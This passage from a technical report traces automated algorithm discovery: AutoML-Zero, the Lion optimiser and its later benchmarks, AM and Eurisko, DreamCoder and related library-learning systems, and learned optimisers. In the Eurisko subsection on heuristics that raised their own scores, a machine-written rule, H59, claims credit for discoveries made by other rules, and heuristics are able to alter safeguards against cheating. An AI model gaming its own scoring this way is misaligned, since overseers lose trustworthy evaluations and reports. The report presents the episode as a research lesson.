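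Real and colleagues had made this search much easier than the full one by fixing the length of each function and allowing only operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. Predict had three slots and three permitted operations, and the solution uses each operation once. Learn had nine slots and eight permitted operations, which gives $8^9$, or about $1.3 \times 10^8$, possible sequences before counting the choice of memory addresses. With the 58 operations available in later experiments, nine slots would give $58^9$, or about $7 \times 10^{15}$, which is roughly 55 million times as many.

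The search found the order of the operations and how they connect, but people had already picked the right ones. This was a rediscovery with a lot of human help, much like BACON's recovery of Kepler's third law.

### How rare good programs are

AutoML-Zero also measured how hard its search space is. On simple linear data, about one in $10^7$ randomly generated programs beat a hand-designed linear model trained by gradient descent. Given the same number of evaluations, evolution was five times as efficient as random search, even though Real and colleagues counted at most one success per evolutionary run.

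On harder tasks, good programs became as rare as one in $10^{12}$, and evolution's lead over random search grew. At 10,000 programs per second, a single core searching at random would need about 17 minutes on average to find a one-in-$10^7$ program and more than three years to find a one-in-$10^{12}$ program. On data labelled by a neural network, random search found nothing. These searches, too, were limited to the necessary operations and to programs of the right length, so good programs must be even rarer without those restrictions.

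Evolution copes better because it can keep partial solutions. In their blog post *AutoML-Zero*, Real and Liang (2020) report that linear models with fixed weights usually appear first, followed by a flawed form of gradient descent and then a corrected one. Each scores better than the one before. Evolution loses this advantage when a structure only helps once all its parts are in place.

Real and Liang compare ordinary architecture search to building a house from prefabricated rooms, and AutoML-Zero to building one from bricks. Smaller building blocks allow more designs, but a smaller share of those designs work well. A search with convolution on its list of operations can select it in one step. A search that had to build convolution from additions and multiplications would need to get a whole series of instructions right, and half a convolution might score no better than none. How much freedom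 a designer can give the search therefore depends on computing power. In a simplified version of the AutoML-Zero search, 53% of runs beat a plain neural network when 1,000 processes worked together, compared with 10% with 100 processes and none with ten.

### The full search on small images

The main experiment dropped most of the restrictions and ran 10,000 processes for five days. Predict and Learn could use 58 operations each and grow to 21 and 45 instructions, respectively. Each task was to tell apart two classes of images from CIFAR-10, such as two kinds of animal, with the images compressed to between 8 and 256 numbers. Real and colleagues used 36 of the 45 possible pairs for the search and the other nine to choose among the results. To add variety, half the processes used handwritten digits instead of CIFAR-10.

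In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a two-layer neural network on the nine unseen pairs of classes. Every task has two classes, so guessing would score about 50%. Real and colleagues then retuned the best program's constants for full-size images. They gave the human-designed models as much computation as they had used to evolve and tune the program.

| Data | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Best evolved program |
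|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet, reduced size | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The search never used the last three datasets, so the program had not merely adapted to CIFAR-10. Four of its features mattered when Real and colleagues removed them one at a time:

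- It adds random noise to the input to make one vector and subtracts the same noise to make another. Removing the noise cost 0.16 percentage points of accuracy.
- It multiplies these two vectors together through a weight matrix, so its prediction depends on products of pixels. Removing this cost 1.46 points.
- It divides each gradient by its own length, so that all gradients have the same size. Removing this cost 1.20 points.
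- It adds up the weight matrices from all training steps and predicts with the total. Removing this cost 4.11 points.

The last feature works in a way that a human programmer would be unlikely to choose. Predict ends by loading the total into the place where the weights belong, and Learn begins by restoring the current weights. Learn doesn't run during the final scoring, so the total stays in place of the weights. The program relies on this quirk of the human-written loop that runs it. But the idea is old. The averaged perceptron of 2002 predicted with weights averaged over training, which gives the same classifications as adding them. Researchers had also already used normalised gradients and multiplicative models.

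A two-layer network is also a weak baseline for images. The strongest image models of the time relied on convolution and batch normalisation, which rescales values using the statistics of a whole batch of examples. AutoML-Zero's language could not express either. The surrounding loop handles one example at a time, so a program cannot refer to a batch. Programs also cannot contain loops or function calls, so the search would have to discover every layer of a deep network separately. Using operations from school mathematics reduces the human bias in a search space, but people also designed the memory and the surrounding loop, and here those designs ruled out two of the field's most useful building blocks.

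### Techniques that appear when the task needs them

Further experiments started from the evolved backpropagation program and changed the task. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs produced a "noisy ReLU", which adds random numbers to the values entering the function and makes it harder for the network to memorise its data. None of the 30 control runs, which had 800 examples, did. Fisher's exact test gives these counts a two-sided p-value of about 0.005, which is weaker evidence than the paper's 0.0005 but still makes chance an unlikely explanation.

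The result for fast training was clearer. When programs could go through the data only ten times, all 30 runs evolved a step size that shrinks during training, compared with 3 of the 30 control runs, which allowed a hundred passes. In the published example, the program replaces the step size with its arctangent at each step, so 0.37 becomes 0.354, then 0.341, and about 0.014 by the 8,000th step. People had long used both techniques, but the controls are evidence that the search found them because they suited the task.

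The third task, which used all ten CIFAR-10 classes, is more relevant to the question of novelty. In 24 of 30 runs, the evolved program calculated the step size from the average of the weight matrix, while no control run did this. Real and colleagues don't know why, and they cite no human precedent. The rule may be an accident of the tasks. They found other programs that set the step size to the length of some vector, because that length happened to be a good value on small inputs. These programs performed badly on larger inputs until someone replaced the formula with a constant by hand. Real and colleagues tested the ten-class rule only on small compressed images, so the paper doesn't show whether it would work elsewhere.

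Real and Liang write that they "have yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". Almost everything they could identify was already known. Still, these rediscoveries are better evidence than Swish of what automated search can find, because people had supplied far less of the answer.

### Lion, a search that starts from AdamW

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave up some of that freedom to get a usable result. They supplied the network and its gradients, and searched only for the training rule, or optimiser.

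They also started from AdamW, the standard human-designed optimiser. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. It moves the weight in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$, so weights with large gradients don't move much further than the rest. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

A candidate optimiser was a list of statements using functions drawn from a set of about 45. Some of these were less elementary than AutoML-Zero's, such as interpolation, which updates a running average in a single statement. Good programs were still very rare in this space. Chen and colleagues tried more than two million random programs, and the best performed well below AdamW. Evolution from a population of AdamW copies did better than random search. It also beat a control that had four times the computing power but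 could change only AdamW's constants, so the gain must have come from changes to the structure.

Each run of the Lion search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Most duplicated earlier ones, which left 20,000 to 30,000 to evaluate, each by training a small network for up to 20 minutes. The complete search would have taken one of Google's TPU chips about 3,000 days. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) left this kind of search out of its experiments because it requires so much computation, noting that Lion needed some 30,000 evaluations per run even with a human-designed starting point.

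The evaluator was also unreliable because the networks Lion was meant to train could be over 10,000 times larger than those used in the search. In many runs, programs kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks and kept only those that still beat the baseline. This reduced the weakness seen in the digit example but required more computation.

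### How people turned the winning program into Lion

The winning program had 21 statements. Software removed eight that had no effect on the result. People then deleted three unnecessary functions and recognised that three of the remaining statements calculated $m/\sqrt{m^2}$, which is the sign of $m$ (1 if $m$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative).

This expression closely resembles AdamW's $m/\sqrt{v}$, except that it squares the average instead of averaging the squares. The sign function was already on the list, and the raw program used it once, but the next line discarded the result. The search seems to have reached its sign rule by altering the formula it started with.

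People also merged two running averages into one. The raw program updates its memory in two steps, with constants of 0.9 and 1.109. Chen and colleagues round 1.109 to 1.1 and multiply it by 0.9 to get Lion's default setting of 0.99. Without rounding, the product is 0.998. A running average with a factor of 0.99 covers roughly the last 100 steps, and one with 0.998 covers more than 500. They credit the default to the search, but rounding evidently played a part.

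The finished rule has three lines:

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the current gradient, $\theta$ the weight, $m$ the momentum, $\eta$ the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay. By default $\beta_1$ is 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is 0.99.

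Suppose a weight is 1, its momentum is 0.02, and the new gradient is $-0.5$, with $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The first line gives $c = 0.018 - 0.05 = -0.032$. Its sign is $-1$, so the weight becomes $1 - 0.0001 \times (-1 + 0.1) = 1.00009$. The momentum becomes $0.0198 - 0.005 = 0.0148$. A gradient of $-50$ would have moved the weight by the same amount, because the weight update uses only the sign of $c$.

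### Lion's human relatives

Rprop, from 1993, already used the signs of gradients. A 2018 method called signSGD did the same for modern networks, and its momentum version, Signum, takes the sign of a running average. Lion differs from Signum in using two constants, one for choosing the direction and another for updating the memory, so it can keep a long history and still respond to the latest gradient. In the example above, Signum with a constant of 0.99 would have taken the sign of 0.0148, which is positive, and moved the weight the other way.

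Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by training vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, with a single constant. On the larger of two models, the single-constant versions reached 79.5% and 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.1% for AdamW and 80.8% for Lion. The part that the search added raised accuracy by about a percentage point, and without it the sign rule was less accurate than AdamW.

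Lion also worked on tasks very different from those used in the search, including image generation and fine-tuning language models. It stores one running average where AdamW stores two, which halved the number of chips needed to train one vision transformer. Google uses it in the system that predicts clicks on its search ads. These results make Lion the clearest example so far of a new component, though it differs only slightly from Signum.

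*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that a separate evolutionary search also found sign-based updates, but combined them with parts of Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. The paper presents this as independent support for Lion. However, the search scored optimisers on runs of only 500 steps, and sign-based updates were the part of Lion that people had already thought of.

### Lion, AdamW and Muon after careful tuning

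Lion's advantage was always smaller on language. When Chen and colleagues trained models of up to 7.5 billion parameters on a large body of text, Lion's perplexity was no better than that of Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, although the models trained with Lion did slightly better on other language tests.

Later comparisons found similar results. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimisers separately on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a comparison that gives both the same setting puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Many earlier papers had also used a poorly tuned AdamW. In one popular recipe, changing only the step size made AdamW twice as fast. After proper tuning, Lion and the other optimisers that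 treat each weight separately had an average speed-up over AdamW of less than 1.2 times.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that sign-based methods such as Lion did poorly with small batches, where each gradient is computed from little data, and much better with large ones. This fits Lion's formula, since a weight whose true gradient is nearly zero still takes a full-sized step, and in a small batch noise determines the direction. AdEMAMix and MARS, two human-designed relatives of AdamW, performed best on their 720-million-parameter models.

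Muon, which people designed in 2024, is now the most prominent challenger to AdamW. While AdamW and Lion treat a weight matrix as a collection of separate numbers, Muon treats it as a matrix, which stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Muon adjusts the momentum matrix to stretch its input by about the same amount in every direction, which keeps a few directions from dominating the update. Lion makes every entry of its update the same size, and Muon does something similar for whole directions.

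Wen and colleagues found that, on small models, Muon and other matrix-based optimisers beat all those that update each weight separately, but their lead over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below MARS, a discrepancy that Wen and colleagues attribute mainly to batch size and tuning. Muon's extra computation can also reduce its lead. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025), Muon reached an 18% lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps, but each pass through the data took 1.45 times as long.

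AdamW was still the usual choice in 2026. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes Adam-style optimisers as the most common in training large language models. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls AdamW the standard but says the evidence from large-scale training favours Muon, citing a result that Muon needs about half the computation. The developers of the Kimi K2 language models use a version of Muon. The reported saving is much larger than Wen and colleagues measured, but their study stopped at 1.2 billion parameters, so Muon's advantage at the largest sizes remains uncertain.

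The search that produced Lion could not have produced Muon. Its functions work on individual entries or reduce whole arrays to single numbers, and they don't include matrix multiplication, which Muon needs. A simple way to even out the stretching is to scale the matrix $X$ down and then repeat

$$X \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}XX^\top X$$

If $X$ stretches some direction by 0.5, three repetitions raise that factor to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The calculation uses only multiplication, transposition, scaling and subtraction, all of which are among AutoML-Zero's 65 operations. But no line of it is useful alone, so a search that rewards partial solutions would have little to build on.

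## Eurisko and DreamCoder, programs that add to their own library

A search that had stored Muon's calculation as a named function could add the whole calculation to a program in one step. AutoML-Zero and the Lion search could not do this because their lists of operations stayed fixed throughout the search.

Some programs name what they find and build on it. The best-known early example is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and which people still cite in arguments about intelligence explosions. A modern example is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2020. Both show what a search gains when its library can grow, though neither designs neural networks.

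### How AM got from lists to numbers

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis. AM had no particular problem to solve. It started with 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, and about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, such as sets, lists, equality and union. Some heuristics proposed tasks, such as "find examples of this concept" or "generalise that one". Others rated how interesting the results were. AM kept the tasks in order of priority, worked on the top one, and added any promising new concept to its library.

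Each concept in AM had a definition, a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. AM made new concepts by altering these programs. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, gives the example of "set of sets", whose program checks that an object is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout produces a test for lists of lists. AM then treated the altered program as a definition and searched for examples.

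AM's most famous step was to delete one instruction from a Lisp program that checks whether two lists are equal. The program compares the first items of the lists, then does the same with the rest of each list. Without the instruction to compare first items, it checks only whether the lists run out together, which tests whether they have equal length. AM then searched for a standard form that would be identical for any two lists of equal length. It found one by replacing every item with the same symbol, so that a list of four identical symbols is, in effect, the number four.

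From there AM reached multiplication and divisors. One of its heuristics was to look at extreme cases, and numbers with extremely few divisors include the primes. AM also conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation, and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. These were all rediscoveries, and Lenat later warned against reading too much into the arithmetic, because he had supplied AM with bags, collections in which items can repeat, and these are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic.

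### Why small changes to Lisp made good mathematics

AM's progress eventually slowed. As it built concepts on top of other concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to such long programs rarely produced anything useful.

Lenat concluded that AM had been searching among small Lisp programs, many of which happened to define mathematical concepts. John McCarthy had based Lisp's design on ideas from the foundations of mathematics, so common mathematical concepts can be written as short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often produces another meaningful program. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke". In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) concluded more broadly that the choice of representation is crucial to forming theories. Lisp filled AM's search space with good designs before the search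 began, as the hand-picked operations did for DARTS.

Others doubted that anyone could tell from the published account how AM worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as a case study of research built on impressive programs with unclear theoretical content, and called its techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat agreed with their general point, though he wished they had picked another program. He conceded some sloppiness in his thesis and said that the 243 rules it listed corresponded to about 150 in the code, some of them very large. In the thesis he had also passed over, as "hacks", some code for putting together and testing small Lisp programs. He denied that this code was specific to mathematics and called its work a fundamental source of AM's power.

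Lenat's diagnosis remains the best available explanation, but no experiment has settled the matter. The diagnosis rests on his own experience with AM rather than on a controlled comparison, such as running the program in a language less suited to mathematics. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, complained in 1987 that AM was a methodological failure despite its novel behaviour, because no follow-up studies had examined what caused its successes and failures. Haase observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the promised generation of automated super-mathematicians had never appeared. AM's source files from about 1977 survive and are easy to obtain through white-flame's *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*.

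### Heuristics that work on heuristics

Lenat thought AM had stalled because its heuristics suited sets, and it could not invent new ones for the fields it opened up. He decided to treat heuristics as concepts too, so that the program could alter them as it altered other concepts. His early attempts, from 1976 on, went badly. Each heuristic consisted of a condition and an action, and either could be more than a page of Lisp. Changing code that long almost always produced a useless heuristic.

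Eurisko became productive once Lenat and the program divided the rules into many small parts, which he called slots. For example, many rules printed a message as they finished, so he created a slot for it and removed that code from the rules. Each slot held one kind of content in a predictable format, so a small change usually gave something sensible. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, the same operations that had failed before began to produce good heuristics.

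In one run, Eurisko tried to generalise a heuristic that had often succeeded by replacing "and" with "or" in the condition that decided when the heuristic might be relevant. The new version came up for consideration far more often but was relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including "never replace 'and' with 'or' in the condition of a heuristic". It followed each rule only with some probability, recorded how well the rules did, and eventually kept two.

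Eurisko could also change its own language by adding new kinds of slot. While it was designing computer chips, the slot that listed a device's parts sometimes held hundreds of entries. Following a heuristic for splitting slots this crowded, Eurisko replaced the parts slot with separate slots for gates, wires and other types of component.

In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts. It rated 200 of them interesting, and human inspection confirmed this. They included 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful kinds of slot. But Lenat reports that none of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. He doesn't compare Eurisko's performance with and without the new slots, so we don't know how much these changes to its language helped. Lenat also gave Eurisko access to the code that controlled the whole program so that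 it could improve it, but its changes always introduced bugs.

### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's most famous success came in the Traveller tournament, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits and the fleets then fight. A player must weigh some fifty factors to design a single ship, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). With ten options for each factor, there are $10^{50}$ possible ships.

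Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships with moderate armour, much like the fleets most entrants would bring. Eurisko altered the fleet's design, simulated a battle between the old and new fleets, and looked for rules that explained why the winner won. It checked these rules against earlier battles and used the ones that passed to guide later changes.

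The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the opponent sank about 15 of them in the first exchange and lost five of its own 20. After four exchanges, Eurisko's side had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. The fleet also included a tiny ship that normal weapons could not hit. Eurisko had found this idea by accident, when the only survivor of a losing fleet was a lifeboat that the other side could not destroy.

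Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships. A general rule from the first contest, to choose a design that is almost but not quite the most extreme, helped it design a key ship for the second. This is some evidence of a reusable component, although both tasks belonged to the same game.

Lenat let Eurisko run overnight and went through its results each morning, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding ones he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%. The winning fleet's design was unusual but perhaps not unique, since a similar, less extreme fleet came second in 1981.

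Many of Eurisko's ideas worked only because of quirks in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat accepted that these were loopholes, not naval insights. Eurisko evaluated its designs against the rulebook, and its lack of common sense helped it find ones that experienced players had ignored.

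Eurisko produced a more practical result in chip design. Lenat's team first had it combine semiconductor materials and electric fields, and it quickly rediscovered well-known devices such as the MOSFET transistor. Their expert thought this level was too low, so the team had Eurisko combine conduction paths instead. It then found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once, which the team made the basic unit of their three-dimensional designs. About one candidate in 500 was interesting, so a program could find devices that would have been impractical to search for by hand.

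### Heuristics that raised their own scores

Eurisko rated every heuristic from 0 to 1,000 by how useful it had been. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, soon reached 999. Lenat's team were excited but could not see what the rule was doing so well. They then found that when other rules produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This kind of exploit was hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against cheating. Lenat eventually stopped them from changing a small part of the program. Another heuristic was to delete all machine-written heuristics because they were terrible. It was machine-written too, and happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

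H59 showed that a growing library adds a weakness to automated search, because a rule that gets credit without doing useful work stays in the library and may influence everything that comes later. The Traveller loopholes were harmless because winning under those rules was the real aim, but H59 corrupted the scores that Eurisko used to decide what to keep.

### DreamCoder's cycle

DreamCoder avoids this problem because its programs have no access to the code that scores them. People give it a set of tasks, each usually described by a few examples of inputs and outputs, and a base language for writing solutions. It then repeats three steps.

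DreamCoder first searches for a program that solves each task, starting with the programs that its current library makes most probable. Next, it looks for structure that recurs in the solutions and stores it as new library functions. Finally, it trains a neural network to predict which library functions a task's solution will need. Besides the solved tasks, the network trains on invented ones, which DreamCoder makes by writing random programs with the library and running them to get their outputs. The next search uses the larger library and the better predictions.

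The second step can find structure that programs share even when their text differs. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Both change the first item and then continue with the rest of the list, and only the change differs. DreamCoder exposes such shared structure by rewriting its solutions in an enormous number of equivalent ways. In this example, the shared structure is `map`, which applies any given function to every item in a list.

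To choose what to store, DreamCoder looks for a library $D$ that makes the following total small:

$$\text{size}(D) + \sum_{x} \min_{p} \text{length}(p \mid D)$$

Here $x$ runs over the solved tasks, and $p$ over the rewritten versions of the programs that solve each one. A long function is worth adding to the library only if it shortens enough solutions.

### Sorting a list with learned functions

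In experiments on lists, DreamCoder learned to sort numbers even though its base language had no sorting function. It built up to sorting through a series of simpler functions, which the list [7, 2, 9] illustrates.

| Function | How it works | Result on [7, 2, 9] |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Goes through the list and keeps the items that pass a test | [7, 9] for the test "greater than 5" |
| Maximum | Uses filter to keep the items that have no larger item in the list | 9 |
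| $n$th in order | Keeps the items with fewer than $n$ smaller items, then takes the maximum | 7 for $n = 2$ |
| Sort | Finds the $n$th in order for $n = 1, 2, 3$ | [2, 7, 9] |

The item 7 has one smaller item, 2 has none and 9 has two. For $n = 2$, the function therefore keeps 7 and 2, and their maximum is 7.

With these functions in the library, the sorting program needs only five calls. The same program written in the base language needs 32, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search would take more than $10^{72}$ years to find it. The program was in the search space from the beginning, as follows from the closure argument, but no practical search in the base language would have found it.

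DreamCoder also made large gains on text editing. It practised on automatically generated tasks, and Ellis and colleagues then tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 programming competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 4 before learning and 86 after. With the competition's larger computing budget, it solved 91, two more than the best competitor.

These figures combine the effects of the library and the neural network. Ellis and colleagues compared the complete system with versions that lacked one or the other. The complete system solved the most unseen tasks in every domain they compared, so both parts contributed. The network is much less useful without the library, because it can predict only functions that already have a name.

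### DreamCoder and the two-part criterion

Cao and Yang's first condition is that a new primitive must save more length than it adds. DreamCoder largely meets this condition because the total it minimises is nearly the same as theirs. It calculates this total only over tasks it has already solved, so none of the lengths are infinite.

The second condition, that some infeasible tasks become feasible, is easier to establish for the whole library than for a single function. The whole library meets it, since sorting was infeasible with the base language and feasible with the final library. If only the "$n$th in order" function were missing, the search could still use filter and maximum, and the sorting program would grow from five calls to ten, still far fewer than the 32 needed in the base language. That function therefore meets the condition on its own only if a ten-call program exceeds the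 search budget.

The competition problems also meet the requirement for independently chosen test tasks, since Ellis and colleagues didn't write them. But the functions DreamCoder learned, such as filter, map and maximum, were already standard in programming. In another experiment, DreamCoder started from arithmetic and general operations on lists, and learned to express 93% of a collection of 60 physical laws. To do this, it built functions for adding and multiplying vectors, which physicists already had. In this report's terms, DreamCoder invents generative primitives, but the ones people recognise are rediscoveries.

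People still supplied the tasks, the base language and the evaluator, which checked each program against the given examples. The choice of tasks matters because DreamCoder can find recurring fragments only in programs it has already written. It needs some tasks that are easy enough to solve at the start and others that share structure with them.

Ellis and colleagues tested how small they could make the base language. They gave DreamCoder a few basic operations from early Lisp, a general means of recursion and 20 simple programming tasks. It rediscovered `fold`, which combines a list's items into one result, and then built other standard list functions. In the sorting experiment, people had supplied `fold`. The rediscovery run took five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time. As with AutoML-Zero, reaching familiar results with less human knowledge took a lot of computation.

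### Faster compression and language models

DreamCoder's compression step was slow because it considered so many ways of rewriting each program. Stitch, from 2023, finds shared fragments much faster. It starts with an empty pattern and fills in one piece at a time, calculating the most that any completed version of the pattern could shorten the programs. If that limit is below the saving from the best pattern so far, Stitch skips all the completed versions. Its developers reported speeds a thousand to ten thousand times those of DreamCoder's compression step, with libraries that compressed the programs as well or better. Stitch can therefore work on larger collections of programs, but it still needs a person or another system to write them.

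LILO, from 2024, combines a language model that writes programs with Stitch, which extracts their common functions. The language model then gives each function a readable name and description. It used the library better when the functions had descriptive names. DreamCoder doesn't need them because it learns when to use a function from practice alone.

A language model told to keep a library may not use it. LEGO-Prover saves lemmas, small proven results meant to help with later mathematical proofs, but in 2025 Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found no case in which a later proof directly reused one. LEGO-Prover's advantage over simply prompting the model also disappeared when they gave both methods the same amount of computation. A library can therefore appear to help when the gain comes from extra attempts, much as an architecture search can appear to help when random sampling would do nearly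 as well. Evidence for a learned building block should include how often later solutions use it and a comparison using equal computation.

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, used a growing library to work on AM's old problem of choosing which concepts to develop. Their method, EvoAbstract, evolves short Python programs that score how interesting a mathematical concept is. One language model writes new versions of the best of these programs. Another periodically extracts useful pieces from the successful ones and adds them to a library that starts empty, so that the first model can use them in later programs. The evolved programs led to better discovery of concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields than hand-written ones.

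The scoring programs guide a separate system, FERMAT, which has nine fixed rules for making new definitions and four for making conjectures. EvoAbstract rewards a scoring program when the search it guides reaches a concept on a prepared list of well-known mathematical concepts. An important concept that no mathematician had thought of would get no reward, so the experiment can show that the system rediscovers known concepts but cannot select for the invention of new ones.

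### Deciding which concepts to keep

FERMAT's rules follow those of HR, an earlier program in the tradition of AM. Llano, Ireland and Pease (2011), in *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation*, show how HR can define the primes from just a table of numbers and their divisors. It counts the divisors of each number and keeps the numbers that have exactly two. HR compares each new table with those it already has, and a match or an overlap suggests a conjecture. When Llano and colleagues used HR to find useful properties of software designs, it produced between 3,000 and 12,000 conjectures per run, very few of which were interesting. They had to add rules based on failed proofs to direct the search and filter its output.

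AM and Eurisko relied on hand-written rules and Lenat's own judgement to decide which new concepts were worth keeping, and DreamCoder relies on compression. A more recent approach is to learn from what mathematicians choose to highlight. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) uses Mathlib, a large collection of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors mark some theorems as main results. It tries to predict these choices from features available as soon as a theorem has a proof, such as the length of the statement and the range of subfields the proof draws on. Given one marked and one unmarked theorem, the features ranked the marked one higher 78% of the time. A language model that saw only the statements did so 76% of the time, and combining the two raised the figure to 81%. The ratio of proof length to statement length, a simple measure of how much a result condenses,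 reached only 69% on its own.

Knowing how often later proofs used each theorem barely improved these predictions. This is encouraging for a program that has to decide what to keep before anyone has used it, and it suggests that closing the verifier gap partly means learning existing human taste. But Gangloff tested theorems, not new definitions, and he measured whether people highlighted a result, which may differ from how useful it later became. A concept like entropy would be harder for such a predictor to judge.

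## Learned optimisers, update rules stored in a neural network

A learned optimiser is a small neural network that does the job of a training rule such as AdamW. Its method is spread across the network's weights, so people cannot read it as they can read the function definitions in DreamCoder's library.

### A network in place of a formula

Gradient descent with momentum keeps one number in memory, $h$, for each weight $\theta$ of the model it trains. When the gradient $g_t$ arrives at step $t$, the rule updates the memory and then the weight:

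$$h_{t+1} = \beta h_t + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha h_{t+1}$$

People fixed the form of these equations and left two constants to tune, the step size $\alpha$ and the share $\beta$ of the old memory to keep. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced both equations with a network $m$:

$$(u_t,\, h_{t+1}) = m(g_t, h_t; \phi), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u_t$$

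For each weight being trained, the network takes in the gradient and the memory, and outputs the change $u_t$ and the new memory. The rule depends on $\phi$, the network's own weights. Momentum is the special case where the memory is a single number, updated as above, and $u_t = -\alpha h_{t+1}$.

The optimiser was an LSTM with two layers of 20 units and about 5,000 weights. It updates each of the model's weights separately, using the same $\phi$ but a separate memory for each, so it can be applied to a model of any size. A digit network with 20 hidden units has about 16,000 weights, so the optimiser runs about 16,000 times per training step.

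The outer loop lets the optimiser train a digit network and adds up the network's loss over all the steps. Backpropagation then computes how to change $\phi$ to lower that sum, and Adam makes the change. The sum covers every step because the final loss alone would give the optimiser feedback only on its last step.

The trained optimiser beat Adam and three other hand-written rules, each with a tuned step size, at training a network to classify digits. It was trained on runs of 100 steps and stayed ahead for 200. It also worked on a network twice as wide and on one with two hidden layers. But it failed when Andrychowicz and colleagues changed the original network's activation function from sigmoid to ReLU, although hand-written rules still work well after that change.

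### Why the representation matters

Searches that alter a program line by line, such as AutoML-Zero, gain little from a half-finished mechanism. But the outer loop that trains a learned optimiser can build a mechanism gradually, because it can change the network's weights by tiny amounts. If carrying over 1% of past gradients improves the optimiser slightly, the outer loop can then try 2%. The resulting mechanism may be one that nobody has named or put on a list of operations.

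Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, describe the outer loss as extremely non-smooth, which makes its exact gradient a poor guide for updating $\phi$. They instead used evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to $\phi$, measures how well the altered optimisers train their models, and shifts $\phi$ towards the better ones. Averaging over the noise smooths the outer loss.

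People still limit the search space when they choose the network's inputs. An optimiser that processes each weight separately cannot express Muon, which needs the whole matrix. The architecture also favours some rules over others. LSTMs and similar networks have gates that blend old memory with new input, which is already close to a running average.

The main disadvantage is that a mechanism stored in $\phi$ is unlabelled, so someone has to discover it before anyone can add it to a library or use it in another optimiser.

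### Taking learned optimisers apart

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, tried to find out what such networks do. They trained optimisers that received only the gradient as input on four small tasks: linear regression, a standard test function with a curved valley (the Rosenbrock function), a toy classification problem, and handwritten digits. On each task, the learned optimiser beat momentum, Adam and RMSProp (a forerunner of Adam) on average loss over the run, even though each of the three used the best of 2,500 settings.

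They first froze the optimiser's memory, fed in gradients of different sizes, and plotted the resulting change in the weight. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the step size. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and gradient clipping, which caps the effect of very large gradients, flattens its ends.

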